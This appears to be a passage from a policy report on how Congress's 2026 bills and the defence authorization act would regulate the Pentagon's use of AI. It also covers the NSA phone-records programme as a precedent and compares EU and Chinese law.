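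Unlike Anthropic's ban, U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, introduced on 8 June, would also cover semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to rank or recommend targets. One commander would be accountable for each engagement, and the military would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A drone that lost its radio link would not be allowed to pick a new target by itself. However, the bill regulates weapon systems, so the Pentagon might argue that it doesn't cover separate targeting software such as Maven.

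All four proposals in the table would leave the decision to launch a nuclear weapon to humans. This is the least disputed of the rules, and members of both parties had already sought it in 2023. It is also narrow, because a president could obey it while relying on a model that had wrongly reported an incoming attack. Gillibrand's bill goes a little further and forbids AI to select nuclear targets, but Liang notes that the Senate committee did not adopt that ban.

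### How far the defence bill has gone

The rules with the best chance of becoming law are in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly bill that sets defence policy. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes it as one of the few bills that Congress treats as "must-pass", so senators try to attach their own proposals to it. Senator Gillibrand's bill to regulate military uses of AI had no co-sponsors when it was announced, and she planned from the start to attach it to the NDAA, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

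The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version 18 to 9 in June, and the House committee approved its own 44 to 12, MeriTalk reported. The Senate committee's Republican majority accepted AI rules that largely follow the Coons-Reed bill. Senator Slotkin saw the rules' inclusion in the committee's starting draft as a sign that the parties agreed. "It wouldn't have made it in there if it were a controversial thing," she said in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

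The Senate committee's text would put the directive's review process into law. Autonomous weapons would need a way for people to supervise and stop them, and the Pentagon would have to keep records of how the weapons selected targets. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) adds that the bill lists prohibited uses and sets up a central record of incidents. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it wasn't trying to hold autonomous weapons back.

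The House version left more to the Pentagon, giving it a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify which commanders were responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force. The Senate version set firmer minimum standards but did not deal directly with the deputy secretary's power to waive the senior review. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell whether that power would survive.

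On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to move towards debating its bill, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026), but the motion needed 60 votes. The House passed its bill on 22 July. Negotiators therefore worked from a bill that the full House had passed and one that only a Senate committee had approved.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the agreed text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 8 December. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it, so it was not yet law. Its research provisions include autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and a trial of data security tools for AI systems.

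Whether the final act limits the Pentagon's use of AI depends mainly on what the negotiators did with two sections of U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Section 1647 covers policy on autonomous weapons and AI purchases, and section 1653 covers human oversight of the use of force. Negotiators often drop or soften provisions in a committee's draft, so the draft is not a safe guide to the final act. In 2025, for example, negotiators dropped a proposal to override state AI laws shortly before that year's act passed. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong limits.

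### Did Anthropic's refusal lead to these proposals?

Anthropic's refusal probably affected the timing and subjects of these bills, but several of the ideas predate its dispute with the Pentagon. Lawmakers proposed the nuclear rule in 2023, and Congress began asking for reports on Directive 3000.09 in the defence act for fiscal 2024.

The ban on using military AI for domestic surveillance is most closely linked to the dispute. Slotkin's bill appeared less than three weeks after the president's order and paired surveillance with autonomous weapons, as Anthropic had. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* presented the bill in the context of the dispute, but neither the release nor the summary from Slotkin's office mentions Anthropic.

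Liang attributes the wave of Senate bills to growing unease about how the administration was changing Pentagon AI policy. The dispute contributed to that unease, as did Hegseth's "any lawful use" memorandum in January and the president's order in June to rewrite the directive. Senators might have responded to the memorandum even if every company had accepted it. But fewer would have noticed a contract clause that nobody refused, so the refusal probably helped prompt the bills.

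### Protecting a company that refuses

None of these proposals is known to protect a supplier from punishment. Gillibrand's bill has no such clause, though it would require suppliers to report security incidents and worrying model behaviour to the Pentagon, in some cases within 72 hours. The Senate defence bill has sections on supply chain risk information and on competition in AI procurement, but neither section's title mentions a supplier's right to set terms. More competition would make a supplier's refusal less effective.

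Congress could give this protection with a short amendment to section 3252 and FASCSA, the two laws for designating supply chain risks. The amendment could state that a restriction a company disclosed before signing a contract is not, by itself, a supply chain risk. It could also require a hearing before any exclusion, except in an emergency that a judge confirmed within days. The government could still stop buying from the company, and could still exclude a company that hid something in its software.

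The Weldon Amendment, which Congress has renewed in spending laws since 2004, is a precedent from American health law. Under it, federal agencies can lose funds if they discriminate against hospitals, insurers or doctors for refusing to provide or pay for abortions. It does not stop a patient from going to another provider. A similar rule for AI companies would protect those that refuse some military uses, but the Pentagon could still turn to many other suppliers.

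Such a law would also protect limits its supporters dislike, such as a ban on using a model to help defend Taiwan. It should therefore not cover restrictions that a company adds to an existing contract, once the military depends on the model.

### Logs, audits and reports to Congress

Congress already receives more information about autonomous weapons than the public does. Basumallik and colleagues describe three duties from recent defence acts:

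- The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09.
- It must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.
- It must notify the committees within 30 days of waiving the directive, in an unclassified document that gives the reasons and the expected duration.

These duties make a quiet waiver riskier for officials, but the Pentagon doesn't have to notify the committees again when it extends a waiver beyond the expected date. An "urgent" exception could last for years after one short notice. Basumallik and colleagues recommend closing this gap.

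Oversight of the models themselves is moving slowly. The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to create a standard way to assess AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025 and had replaced it by the autumn of 2026, so it can adopt and replace a model before the first required assessment. The requirement also covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, and a small intelligence team could do a great deal of surveillance with a system below that threshold.

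Intelligence agencies have a separate duty to track their AI's performance, including its "lawfulness", according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. Each agency assesses itself under that rule. An outside auditor would be more useful, particularly one who could count how many Americans a system had profiled.

Gillibrand's bill would require logs detailed enough for an investigation, and the Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a new category of high-risk AI. In extraordinary circumstances, it could notify them up to 48 hours after deployment. Reports like these would fix the weakness Anthropic could do least about, its inability to see what happened on classified networks. But they would not force anyone to act on the information, and Congress has not yet acted on what it knows about data purchases.

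### The phone records programme as a test of the law

The Pentagon's main answer to Anthropic was that the law and its own rules already prevented what the company feared. The NSA's phone records programme is a reason to doubt that answer, because it continued for years even though the law did not allow it.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks, let the FBI obtain business records with an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. From 2006 the records had to be "relevant" to an authorised investigation. That May the government persuaded the court that nearly everyone's call records could qualify. It argued that analysts needed the whole collection to search it for the contacts of a few suspects. The records listed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said.

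Nobody could have learned this by reading the statute. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the programme from the intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act. Secrecy rules prevented him from explaining why.

On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden had leaked. It required a unit of the phone company Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls every day. The ACLU sued within a week. On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that section 215 had never authorised the programme, because the government's reading of "relevant" had practically no limit. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next month, and bulk collection ended that November.

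If an official had said in 2010 that the law did not allow the NSA to collect these records, the official would have been right, as the appeals court later found, but the NSA was collecting them anyway. A new law on military AI could fail in the same way. Government lawyers might secretly decide that profiling ten million people was not "mass" surveillance, or that a commander who had approved a whole campaign had exercised "appropriate" judgment.

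Secrecy also kept the programme out of ordinary courts. In February 2013, less than four months before the leak, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance law in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*. The lawyers, journalists and campaigners who had sued could not show that the government was sure to intercept their messages. The ACLU could sue over the phone records only because it was a customer of the company named in the leaked order, which gave it proof that the NSA held its records.

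The phone companies were better placed to object because they received the orders and could challenge them before the secret court. In August 2013, a judge on that court noted that none had ever challenged a bulk order. Verizon challenged one early the next year and lost. Company resistance was therefore no more reliable than the law in this case, although Qwest had refused an earlier request that came without a court order.

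A law also needs someone to enforce it, and for military AI that would mostly be the executive branch. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody for StellarWind, the warrantless surveillance programme that began in 2001. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. That month he also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that had examined the phone records programme, leaving it with too few members to do most of its work. Gillibrand's bill contains no penalties and gives people no right to sue, so Congress would have to respond if the Pentagon broke the bill's rules.

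Even so, once the phone records programme was public, a court and Congress ended it, which no company's refusal had done. The new law left the records with the phone companies and let the NSA request only those connected to particular targets. It also required public statistics, which showed that in 2017 the NSA received 534 million call records while following 40 targets, far more than most people had expected from a targeted programme. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting three years of records because phone companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive. It shut down the targeted programme the following year.

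The reform worked better than the original law because Congress combined a clearer rule with regular public reporting. A law on military AI could also give people a right to sue without first proving secret surveillance. It could let a supplier's engineers with security clearances report a suspected breach directly to a judge or a congressional committee. The company could then give public authorities evidence without deciding on its own whether an operation should stop.

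### The EU and China

The EU's AI Act, the world's best-known AI law, would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because national governments have kept responsibility for those matters. Its ban on systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, for instance, doesn't bind an army that uses such a system only for defence. The Act would apply if the police later used the same system for ordinary law enforcement.

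Other European law applies to some national security work because it regulates the companies involved. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments could not make phone and internet companies pass traffic and location data to the security services indiscriminately. The ruling gave European companies a legal reason to refuse such orders. But an AI company that wanted to keep its model out of autonomous weapons would have to rely on its contract, as Anthropic did, unless a national law gave it grounds to refuse.

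Chinese companies have much less room to refuse. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and its Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when security agencies lawfully request data. China's personal information law also covers government bodies, so officials are subject to some rules. But the Communist Party oversees both the courts and the security services, which makes it hard for a company to challenge either. Anthropic obtained a court order against the US president's ban within 27 days, which no Chinese AI company could expect to do.
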